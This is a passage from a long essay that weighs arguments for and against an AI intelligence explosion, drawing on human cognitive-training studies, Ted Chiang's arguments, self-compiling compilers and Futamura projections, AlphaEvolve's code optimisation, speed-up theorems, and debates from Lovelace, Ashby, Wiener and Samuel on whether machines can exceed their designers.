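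Another experiment gave older adults four times the usual time for each question. They solved as many questions as people taught the relevant skills by instructors, but made more mistakes on the hardest ones. In Sunehag's terms, the extra time moved people along their existing profile, while teaching changed the profile by reducing the work needed for a good score. The number of correct answers alone would not have distinguished the effect of extra time from that of teaching.

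In a study of 204 people with an average age of 72, ten hours of lessons in two kinds of reasoning raised test scores by about half a standard deviation or more, and the gains lasted at least six months. Scores rose only on tests similar to the ones the researchers had used to design the lessons.

Commercial brain training has had similarly narrow results. Daniel Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that companies and their supporters cited as evidence. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the exercises, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life. Many of the studies had no comparison group doing another plausible activity, so participants' expectations might explain part of the gains.

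School has broader effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison of IQ scores would exaggerate what school does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies that got round this problem in different ways, and their estimates of the gain per extra year of school varied with the method:

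| How the studies separated schooling from prior ability | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for a test taken before the extra schooling | about 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a change in the school-leaving age | about 2.1 |
| Comparing children of nearly the same age on either side of a school-entry cutoff | about 5.2 |

All three methods point to a real gain. It is less clear whether school improves a general ability or a collection of skills that IQ tests use. Either way, years of varied teaching seem to produce a gain that a few weeks of one exercise cannot. The same may be true of other learners, so narrow results from a short course are weak evidence about what a long and varied one could achieve.

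### Galton, Ericsson and the missing maximum

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who pioneered the study of inherited ability, thought that everyone has a fixed maximum. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he compared the mind to a muscle. Someone who takes up exercise gains strength quickly, then more slowly, until the gains stop. Galton thought that students likewise discover their limits by competing with others, and that no effort will take them further.

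The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who spent his career studying experts, took nearly the opposite view. In an interview quoted in Neuroanthropology's *Talent* (2009), he said that, except in some sports, nothing about a person's brain or body prevents them from becoming an expert. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which Ericsson wrote with William Chase and Steve Faloon, gives the example of a student who could at first repeat about 7 random digits after hearing them once, which is normal. After more than 230 hours of practice, the student could repeat 79. The student was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for a mile.

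Galton's reasoning would have put this student's maximum at about seven digits, since most people stay there all their lives. Training took the student far past that, but it left the student's memory for other things much as it was. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, the student could again recall only about six.

Studies of experts cannot show that anyone could become one, because people who gain little from practice tend to give up and so are missing from the studies. Giving a mixed group the same training, as Baltes and Kliegl did, is more informative. Practice improved almost everyone's recall, but even late in the programme people largely kept their rank within their own age group, with correlations between sessions of about 0.90 for the younger adults and 0.83 for the older ones. Ackerman (2013), reviewing the dispute over elite performance, calls the extreme positions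 "fundamentally silly", because nature and nurture are both necessary and neither is enough.

Even so, nobody can determine a person's ceiling from their genes. Biologists use the term "norm of reaction" for the way one set of genes leads to different results in different environments. A person's ceiling would be the best result their genes could produce in any possible environment. People have tried only some of these environments, and the best one may not exist yet.

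One example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and damages the growing brain, usually causing severe intellectual disability. In the early 1950s, doctors devised a diet low in phenylalanine. Children who start it in the first weeks of life generally grow up with normal intelligence, although the diet does not change their genes. Before this treatment existed, a careful scientist could have studied every known case and concluded that these genes set a very low ceiling on intelligence.

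Baltes (1997), in *On the Incomplete Architecture of Human Ontogeny*, makes the same point about whole populations. Literacy spread over recent centuries because of schools and culture rather than new genes. In a society without writing, everyone would score zero on a reading test, so the scores couldn't be used to tell who could learn to read. Baltes also insists that development, though open, has limits. When a supposed ceiling proves too low, a higher one may still exist, but any estimate of it should name the training and surroundings that people have tried.

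### Chiang's two arguments from people

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (*The New Yorker*, 2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang draws on human experience to argue against an intelligence explosion. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 who works out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. The second person then raises a third person's to 400, and so on. Chiang argues that if intelligence worked like this, we should already see easier versions of it. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's from 70 to 100.

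This is a little too strong. The doctors who devised the phenylketonuria diet gave many children far higher IQs than they would otherwise have had, and teachers seem to raise IQ by a point or more a year. But the diet prevents damage and does little to reverse it, and schooling adds points too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion. Neither makes the people it helps especially good at inventing the next way to raise intelligence.

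A more serious reply is that clever people may have failed because brains are so hard to alter. By Lennie's figures, a neuron in the human cortex has about 17,500 connections, and the whole cortex has some 330 trillion. No one can measure the strengths of these connections in a living person, let alone adjust them and see what happens. A computer can read and change every one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. Engineers with ordinary human brains have made AI models much more capable, as results on Anthropic's test of speeding up AI training code show.

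Chiang has a second argument, which this reply does not address. Someone with an IQ of 300 might be able to raise other people only to 200, and the process would stop there. The definition of a very intelligent machine does not guarantee that it can build something better than itself. Showing that an explosion is likely would require evidence about how much each generation adds to the next.

Chiang also argues that better tools don't make people more intelligent. Multiplication is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, but Chiang would not call a person smarter for using Arabic numerals. Someone with a wrench will tighten a bolt better than someone with pliers, but the wrench doesn't make them stronger. To compare two people fairly, we have to give them the same tools. On this view, humans today are no more intelligent than humans ten thousand years ago, but they inherit better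 tools.

The comparison with a wrench is not quite right, because a person can put a wrench down, but someone who has learned to multiply 47 by 26 as 940 plus 282 carries the method in their head. If the boundary includes the whole person as they are now, learning the method raised their ceiling for mental arithmetic, but if it includes only what they had before they learned any arithmetic, the method is outside help, like a calculator. Chiang's use of "smarter" fits the second boundary, while an employer looking for someone to do sums would use the first.

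Baltes and Kliegl's experiment comes close to the fair comparison that Chiang asks for, because everyone got the same mental tool. The tool helped both groups, but the gap between them grew, which supports Chiang's view that people differ in something besides their tools. The experiment also shows how much a tool can add, since younger adults went from fewer than ten words to 23.6 after a couple of lessons.

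In a language model, learned methods are harder to separate from underlying intelligence. Training a model to multiply changes the same weights that hold its other abilities, and nobody can reliably divide those weights into the two. Testers can still compare two models by giving them the same calculator, prompt and time. But a model that has learned better methods may be as dangerous in a cyberattack as one with more underlying intelligence.

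Chiang accepts that civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively. Newton was already very intelligent when he invented calculus, and it mainly benefited later mathematicians, who used it to invent more powerful methods. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after publishing the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs in DNA research. Chiang concludes that a human-level program running for a century in isolation would achieve little, and that matching humanity's rate of innovation might take roughly eight billion such programs.

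### What developers can do with software

Part of that estimate depends on every person having to learn from childhood, whereas a program can be copied. Only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics, so Chiang suggests that developers might have to create several thousand human-level programs to get one physicist. But once they had one, a second would need only the computing power to run it. Anthropic, for example, did not have to train each of the Claude agents in its weak-supervision study separately.

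Chiang's point about Watson and Crick still matters, because a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots and learn less from talking to each other than a thousand people with different educations would. Developers have to create the variety that a human population already has, which they can do by giving the copies different instructions and information or by using different models.

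Developers can also enlarge a program by training a bigger model or buying more chips and electricity. An adult can't add another billion neurons to their cortex and, as Lennie's calculation shows, could not easily supply the energy for much more firing. Greater size alone doesn't guarantee improvement, and the cost may rise faster than the benefit, but money limits a program's growth much less strictly than the skull limits the brain's.

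Editing a model is harder than it sounds. Chiang points out that scientists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still do not fully understand its behaviour. Developers may similarly be able to read all of a model's weights without understanding them. But they don't always need to understand a change to use it. They can try a thousand small changes on a thousand copies, test each one and keep the best. Nobody could do that with a person's brain, because a bad change might be permanent and there would be no original to go back to.

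Saved copies also make software much easier to test than people. The older adults who took the same reasoning tests eight times improved simply by taking them. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes starts its thousandth attempt in the same state as its first. Baltes and Kliegl had to compare older people with a separate group of younger people, and they could not completely rule out that generational differences explained part of the gap. A developer, however, can keep last year's model and run it beside its successor on the same new problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

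## The compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's essay also describes a program that improves itself once and then stops. The program is a compiler. Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which people can read but processors cannot run. A compiler translates the source code into an executable, a file of instructions for the processor. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) gives the example of a C program that raises one number to the power of another. Its executable looks nothing like the source code but does the same job, returning 9 when given 3 and 2.

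The same source code can be compiled into many executables that give the same answers but run at different speeds. An optimising compiler tries to produce a fast one. For example, if a program converts days to minutes by multiplying by 24 and then by 60, the compiler can replace both steps with one multiplication by 1,440.

A compiler is a program too, so somebody has to compile it. Chiang starts with CompilerZero, which runs slowly and produces slow executables. A programmer writes the source code for an optimising compiler and translates it with CompilerZero. The result is CompilerOne, which produces fast executables but runs slowly because CompilerZero made it. The programmer then gives CompilerOne its own source code and gets CompilerTwo, which produces fast executables and also runs fast. If CompilerOne takes an hour to compile a web browser, CompilerTwo might take half an hour. But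 when the programmer gives CompilerTwo the same source code, the result is another copy of CompilerTwo, which is no faster.

To see why, call the source code *S*:

CompilerZero(*S*) = CompilerOne

CompilerOne(*S*) = CompilerTwo

CompilerTwo(*S*) = CompilerTwo

CompilerOne and CompilerTwo both come from *S*, so if nothing has gone wrong, they produce the same output from the same input, though one is faster. Since CompilerOne turned *S* into CompilerTwo, CompilerTwo must also turn *S* into CompilerTwo. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, a value that a process turns into itself. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this property to find bugs. They build GCC three times, using each build to compile the next, and check that the second and third versions match.

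CompilerTwo has reached its full potential if the source code is fixed and compiling itself is the only change allowed. Its ceiling has not changed since the programmer finished writing the code. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* distinguishes greater intelligence from greater efficiency, which means solving the same problems faster or with less memory, and CompilerTwo gained only efficiency.

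An executable can contain information that is missing from its source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, gave an example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer first writes 11 in the compiler's source code and compiles it. The 11 can then be replaced with `\v`, because the new executable already translates one into the other. Every later version inherits the number, although it no longer appears in the source code. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". A person still had to supply the number, and recompiling only preserved it.

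### Specialising the specialiser

Compiling is a simple way to apply a program to itself, and a more elaborate way might go further. In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described one that uses a program specialiser, which takes a program and part of its input and produces a new program that needs only the rest of the input. For example, given a program that raises numbers to a power and the exponent 2, a specialiser produces a program that squares numbers.

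Futamura's idea also needs an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it first. An interpreter takes two inputs, the source code and whatever data that code works on. If a specialiser builds the source code into the interpreter, the result is an executable that needs only the data, so the specialiser has done a compiler's job. Futamura then applied the specialiser to itself:

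| Program to specialise | Input to build in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A C interpreter | A C program | An executable of that C program |
| The specialiser | A C interpreter | A C compiler |
| The specialiser | The specialiser | A compiler generator, which turns interpreters into compilers |

Researchers in Copenhagen first got all of this working on a computer in 1985, according to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013). This means a person who has written a C interpreter can get a C compiler without writing one.

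The next step produces nothing new, because the compiler generator is a specialiser with a copy of the specialiser built in. Running it on any program gives the same result as specialising the specialiser to that program, so running it on the specialiser gives the compiler generator again. Glück (2009) proved in *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?* that this happens however powerful or weak the specialiser is, even if it does no useful optimisation. A program's ability to reproduce itself is therefore no sign of intelligence, and we can infer little about what other programs could do from the point at which it stops changing. Glück also points out that the compiler generator becomes useful again when somebody gives it a different specialiser.

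### From compilers to AI

Chiang calls compilers a useful precedent for thinking about an intelligence explosion, which is weaker than saying that they prove it impossible. Spelled out as an argument, the inference would be:

- A compiler that compiles itself soon stops improving.
- A self-improving AI system would also be a program that produces programs.
- Whatever stops the compiler would stop any program that produces programs.
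- Therefore, a self-improving AI system would soon stop improving.

The claim about compilers is true as long as the source code, settings and processor type stay the same. The comparison with AI is also reasonable, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. The weak premise is that the same obstacle would stop both. A compiler has to preserve what its source code does, and the source code never changes because no part of the process proposes new code, tests it and keeps the better version. An AI system that helps build its successor can do all three. It may still run out of improvements, but it would be for a different reason.

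Chiang also argues from history, and this argument is harder to dismiss. Compilers have been compiling themselves since the 1960s and have improved enormously, but people made the improvements. This was largely true when Chiang wrote it in 2021, although Google researchers had already trained neural networks to make some of a compiler's decisions. Since then, AI systems have started to rewrite compilers' source code.

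### Programs that search for better programs

An early example was Google DeepMind's AlphaDev. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) turned low-level programming into a game in which each move added an instruction to a short program, and AlphaDev earned rewards for programs that sorted numbers correctly and quickly. It found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The maintainers of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, added the routines to its standard C++ library.

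Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system, which uses the company's Gemini language models to propose programs. Users supply instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Gemini suggests changes to the program, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best correct versions go into a database that is used to generate the next round of suggestions.

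AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also sped up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini's code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped to train the models it depends on.

We can also calculate from these two figures how much more it could gain from the same operation. A 23% increase in speed reduces the time an operation takes by about 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the operation had been taking up only about 5%, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Larger gains have to come from other parts of the process. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to help design the company's next AI chips.

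The faster multiplication gives the same answer as before, so Gemini's gain resembles CompilerTwo's in this respect. But AlphaEvolve can also change other code, and Google can use the saved time for more training.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite part of a compiler, focusing on a decision called inlining. When one part of a program calls another, the compiler can replace the call with a copy of the called code. This avoids the extra work of making the call and often allows further simplification, but too many copies make the program bigger. Finding the best set of choices for a large program is impractical, so compilers follow rules of thumb that people have refined over decades.

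In each round, Gemini wrote a new inlining rule, and the system rebuilt LLVM with it, compiled a test program and measured the result. LLVM's existing checks prevented any inlining that would have changed what the program did, so a bad rule could make a program larger or slower but not incorrect. The search started with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, it had found a rule that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than the human-written rule did. The new rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the human-written one. It is unclear whether a rule that also had to make programs fast would be as short.

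The search for speed came even closer to Chiang's example, because the test program was clang, a compiler built on LLVM. The system was therefore changing a compiler's source code to make the compiler itself run faster. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck after 60 rounds with a rule that left clang 2.4% slower than the human-written rule did. Gemini 3 Pro started from scratch and did not beat the human-written rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. But when Chen, Novikov and colleagues started Gemini 3 Pro from the older model's best rule, it found one that made clang 0.61% faster than the human-written rule did. Without that last result, either earlier plateau could easily have been mistaken for the limit.

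The gain of 0.61% is small, and people chose the goal, built the test and supplied the newer model. The faster compiler also gained no ability to devise further improvements, because Gemini devised them and its weights did not change. Magellan shows that a compiler's source code can improve without people rewriting it, but it does not show that one improvement makes the next easier.

### Optimising for everything at once

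Another of Chiang's arguments from compilers concerns generality. The more a compiler's designers know about the programs it will translate, the better they can make it. Halide, for example, is a language only for image processing, and its compiler can produce code that matches or beats what experts write by hand. But a compiler can't be written in Halide, so Halide's compiler cannot compile itself. A compiler that compiles itself needs a general-purpose language, and general-purpose compilers have more trouble matching human experts. "How much can you optimize for generality?" Chiang asks. An intelligence explosion seems to require unlimited improvement across every kind of situation, including new ones, and Chiang wants better evidence that this is possible than success at specialised tasks.

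Most of AI's earlier successes in science, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, relied on methods that people had designed for one task, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses general-purpose models instead, and it has outdone AlphaTensor, which the company built specifically for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method from 1969 reduced this to 49. AlphaTensor improved on 49 only in binary arithmetic, but AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

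AlphaEvolve has also improved code that a compiler had already optimised. It made an implementation of FlashAttention, an operation that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler. Chiang noted that people could beat compilers at this work because they knew what a program was for, and a general-purpose model can now use such knowledge too.

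A general system doesn't have to be the best tool for every job if it can make specialised tools. Gemini would be a slow and expensive way to schedule work in a data centre, but it could help write a short program that does this well. Similarly, a compiler for a general-purpose language cannot match Halide's compiler at image processing, but programmers can use a general-purpose language to write that compiler.

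In the strictest sense, improvement in generality cannot be unlimited. Yampolskiy cites the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Prediction has a similar limit. In English, guessing that "u" follows "q" is nearly always right. Averaged over every possible sequence of letters, that guess is right only once in 26 times, and so is any other. But nobody needs a system that works equally well on every possible sequence. Real languages, programs and physical processes have patterns, and a system that learns those patterns can get better at most of the tasks people care about.

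Yampolskiy goes too far in arguing that every change brings gains in some areas and losses in others. CompilerTwo does everything CompilerOne does, only faster. Trade-offs are common in practice, though, and some tasks have a definite limit. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no amount of intelligence could force a win against a perfect opponent. Chiang is right that nobody has demonstrated unlimited optimisation for generality, but an AI system could surpass people at programming and AI research without it.

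### Problems with no fastest program

For some tasks, programmers know roughly how fast the best program could be. Any method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so a cleverer programmer could reduce that maximum by at most about 5%.

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, describes a yes-or-no problem of this kind. For any program that solves it in *T* steps, another solves it in a number of steps at most proportional to the natural logarithm of *T*. Ignoring constant factors, if one program takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps on very large inputs, another takes about 230. There is also a faster program than that one, and so on without end.

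*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) explains why Blum's speed-up theorem is of little practical help to self-improving software. Blum's proof uses artificial problems. Each faster program skips some of the slower program's long calculations and looks up the answers for small inputs in a table instead. If the table is too short, the program gives wrong answers. A long enough table always exists, but there is no general way to work out how long it has to be. Blum later proved that, when the required speed-up is large enough, no program can turn every correct program for such a problem into a sufficiently faster one. The faster program may also save time only on inputs too large for anybody to use.

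Blum's theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program for software to arrive at. It does not show that intelligence can grow without limit, because ordinary problems may have a fastest program, and a system cannot use a faster program that it cannot find.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) avoids Blum's result by considering only programs with a proof that they are correct and finish within a stated time. It describes a single program that spends 10% of its time going through every possible proof in order to find such programs, 10% calculating their time limits for the current input, and 80% running the one with the lowest limit so far. If the time limits are easy to calculate, then on large enough inputs Hutter's program takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof. It would eventually use methods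 that no human has discovered, without anyone changing its source code.

The drawback of Hutter's program is the time it needs to find the proof. Hutter's bound on this delay more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof's length, and for a proof of only 1,000 bits it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. Given unlimited computing time, Hutter's program would have almost no room for improvement, but nobody could wait that long. Magellan isn't guaranteed to find the best program, but Gemini's suggestions were much better than trying every possibility in order. With another program tuning the numerical settings, Magellan needed only 100 attempts, which took about five hours, to find an inlining rule that made the search application over 5% smaller.

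## Can a program exceed what its designer put into it?

Hutter's program would eventually use methods that Hutter never thought of, although everything it did would follow from code he wrote. People have long argued about whether such a machine goes beyond its designer. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), asked this question about chess in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952).

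In Ashby's sense, a machine "outplays" its designer only if it wins by better strategy. A machine can also win by looking further ahead, much as a calculator beats an engineer at multiplication, but Ashby set that advantage aside. If the designer looks three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead too. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which introduces several of Ashby's papers, connects the question of whether a machine can outplay its designer to the argument from design, an old argument for the existence of God. That argument assumes that no machine can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby thought that a machine could, if it used information from its own experience.

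Ashby's proposed chess machine would find new strategies by using a random source, such as a Geiger counter, to vary its play. It would keep the variations that won games and drop the ones that lost, as natural selection does with mutations. When Ashby presented the idea at a conference in March 1952, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information, since the clicks of a Geiger counter have nothing to do with chess.

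Bigelow was right about the clicks. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* uses a cubic centimetre of air to make a similar point, that the right answer is easy to produce but hard to pick out. If each molecule's turns to the left or right count as zeros and ones, 73 turns are enough to encode a formula of 13 symbols. By Ashby's calculation, the molecules' turns encode cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 more than 100,000 times a second, and the false formula cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 2 just as often.

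The chess machine selects by the results of games, so the information comes from those results. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A game that can end in a win, a draw or a loss supplies at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. A thousand games supply at most about 200 bytes, but the designer does not have to know any of it beforehand.

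Ashby also answered critics who said that a device can select only what its designer made it select. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The small selection has led to a much larger one, but only because somebody had already compiled the directory. The example shows that the information can come from someone other than the designer, but it does not show that a machine can do without that information.

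Random variation can also be far too slow. Suppose a machine has 1,000 settings with 100 possible values each. If it can only test complete combinations, it has 10²⁰⁰⁰ to try. If it can test each setting separately, it needs at most 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. A chess game produces only one result for dozens of moves, so a learning machine needs some way to judge positions before the game ends.

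### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in 1843, more than a century before Ashby's paper. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing discussed this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If it means that machines never do anything really new, Turing replied, people may not either, since their original work may develop from what they were taught. If it means that machines never surprise us, it is false, because they often surprised Turing. A critic could say that this only showed that Turing had predicted them carelessly. Turing answered that the critic was making the mistake, common among philosophers and mathematicians, of assuming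 that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it".

The rules of chess fit on a page or two. They determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody knows the answer.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He pointed to IBM's draughts program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

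The programmer was Arthur Samuel, who published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Samuel did not deny losing to the program, and had reported a year earlier that it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. But he insisted that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the program seemed to have were the programmer's own or were derived from them by the programmer's rules.

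The program scored each position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied a list of features but not the right weights. To find these, the program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and used those scores to better estimate the value of the current position. If its formula had given the current position a different score, it adjusted the weights to bring that score closer to the estimate. This let it learn from every move instead of waiting for the result of the game. It also played against a copy of itself with fixed weights, and when the learning version won, the copy adopted the winner's weights.

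Wiener and Samuel agreed on the facts but meant different things by "put in". Samuel counted everything that followed from his instructions, including the winning weights. By that definition, programmers put in everything their programs will ever do, so the principle that a program can't exceed what its designer put in rules nothing out. Wiener counted only what the designer knew, which makes the weights new. Samuel's definition is useful for deciding who is responsible for a machine's behaviour, but Wiener's is more useful for predicting and controlling it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand every step a machine takes, but warned that they might do so only after it had finished.

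The program's list of features still limited it. Wiener noticed that it was clumsy late in the game, when few pieces remain and manoeuvring matters more than attack, because it used the same weights throughout. The best single set of weights has to compromise between the earlier game and the endgame. With that formula fixed, more practice could not raise the program's ceiling. Wiener suggested letting it learn a second policy for the endgame.

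### The argument from information

Lovelace's objection has a modern form that uses information theory:

- A closed program receives nothing from outside after it starts.
- Processing what it already has cannot add information.
- Greater intelligence requires more information.
- Therefore, a closed program cannot become more intelligent.

Two theorems support the claim about processing. The first uses mutual information, *I*(*W*; *X*), which is the average number of bits that learning *X* tells you about *W*. If *W* is a fact about the world, *X* is the program's data and *Y* is anything it computes from that data, then

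*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

Under the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. Suppose someone rolls a fair eight-sided die and tells a program only that the result is above four. The roll had three bits of uncertainty, and the program has received one of them. However long it computes, and even if it uses random numbers from a Geiger counter, it will still have four equally likely answers.

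The second theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. If a procedure *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *x*. For a closed program, *x* is the program at the start and *f* means "run it for this many steps". Even if the number of steps is around 10³⁰, writing it down takes only a little over 100 bits. By this measure, a sealed computer that spent centuries rewriting its own software would gain about as much information as a dozen characters of text, plus the constant. It could gain more by recording clicks from a Geiger counter, but they would be of no use to it.

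### A chess endgame table

A chess endgame table is a closed program that shows what the two theorems leave out. It lists every position with a certain set of pieces, along with the result of best play. For a king and rook against a lone king, it has at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 entries, one for each way of placing the three pieces and choosing who moves.

To fill in the table, a program works backwards:

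1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player who is to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes, then marks the rest as draws.

The code fits on a few pages, while the finished table takes about half a megabyte at one byte per entry. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of that code plus a constant. The data-processing inequality holds trivially here, because the rules already determine every result. That leaves no uncertainty about *W*, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

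Such a table is very useful to someone who has to choose a move in a few seconds. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, computed one for a king and queen against a king and rook. It showed that the side with the queen could always win within 31 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with the queen against the table within 50 moves. He failed on his first attempt and won on his second in exactly 50. Thompson had not told the program how to defend like that, because he didn't know how to do it himself.

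The table raises the program's ceiling if the budget is one second per move and the fixed parts are the program's code and the data it had saved before computing the table. A closed program can therefore raise its own ceiling, and the argument from information fails for machines with a limited budget. If the budget also covers the time needed to compute the table, the table doesn't raise the ceiling, because the program could already reach that ability within the budget.

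A table stops improving once it is complete, because nobody can play that endgame better. Finished tables help build tables for endgames with more pieces, because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces. But each extra piece multiplies the number of positions, and with seven pieces there are more than 400 trillion.

### What a limited observer can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the classical theorems mislead people about learning because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from an endgame table. The paper's measure of information limits the observer's computing time.

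Take some data *X* and consider every program *P* that can predict it within the limit. Anyone who describes the data with the help of *P* needs |*P*| bits for the program itself and, on average, E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))] bits for whatever it fails to predict. The best program is the one that makes the total

|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

as small as possible. Its length is the data's epiplexity, which is the structure that an observer with this budget can learn. The other part is the time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to that observer. If the best description of some data consists of a 10,000-bit program and 700,000 bits of corrections, the epiplexity is 10,000 bits. A long series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it. Neither does "01" repeated a million times, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

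To test whether computation can create this kind of structure, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, similar to the row in Sunehag's example. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three such values have eight possible combinations, so a list of eight digits specifies a rule. They ran three rules for 48 steps each and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first.

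| Rule | How training went | What the computation produced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The networks quickly learned to predict the result | Little noise and little structure |
| 30 | The networks made no progress | Much noise and almost no structure |
| 54 | The networks improved slowly and kept improving | Some noise and much structure |

The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps. The networks differed in what they could learn because of what happened when the rules ran, and nobody could have predicted those differences from the length of the code.

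A follow-up experiment with rule 54 showed how much this structure depends on the computing budget. Networks that predicted row 64 directly learned more structure as their budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out every fourth intermediate row did better, and their epiplexity was much lower. They had probably learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. Much of the structure that the other networks learned was a substitute for computation that exceeded their budget.

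Rearranging data can also change what a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on online chess games written in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information in the classical sense. But working out the moves from the board is much harder than working out the board from the moves, and the board-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the networks trained on the board-first version solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A program could rearrange its own training data in this way without outside help.

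A learner may even need skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to solve the crime, whereas the author may have chosen the culprit before starting to write. In a controlled version, a short program generated sequences of symbols using a table of probabilities, part of which the researchers hid from a network. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do. This is a reason to doubt that a model trained on human writing is limited to the abilities its writers used.

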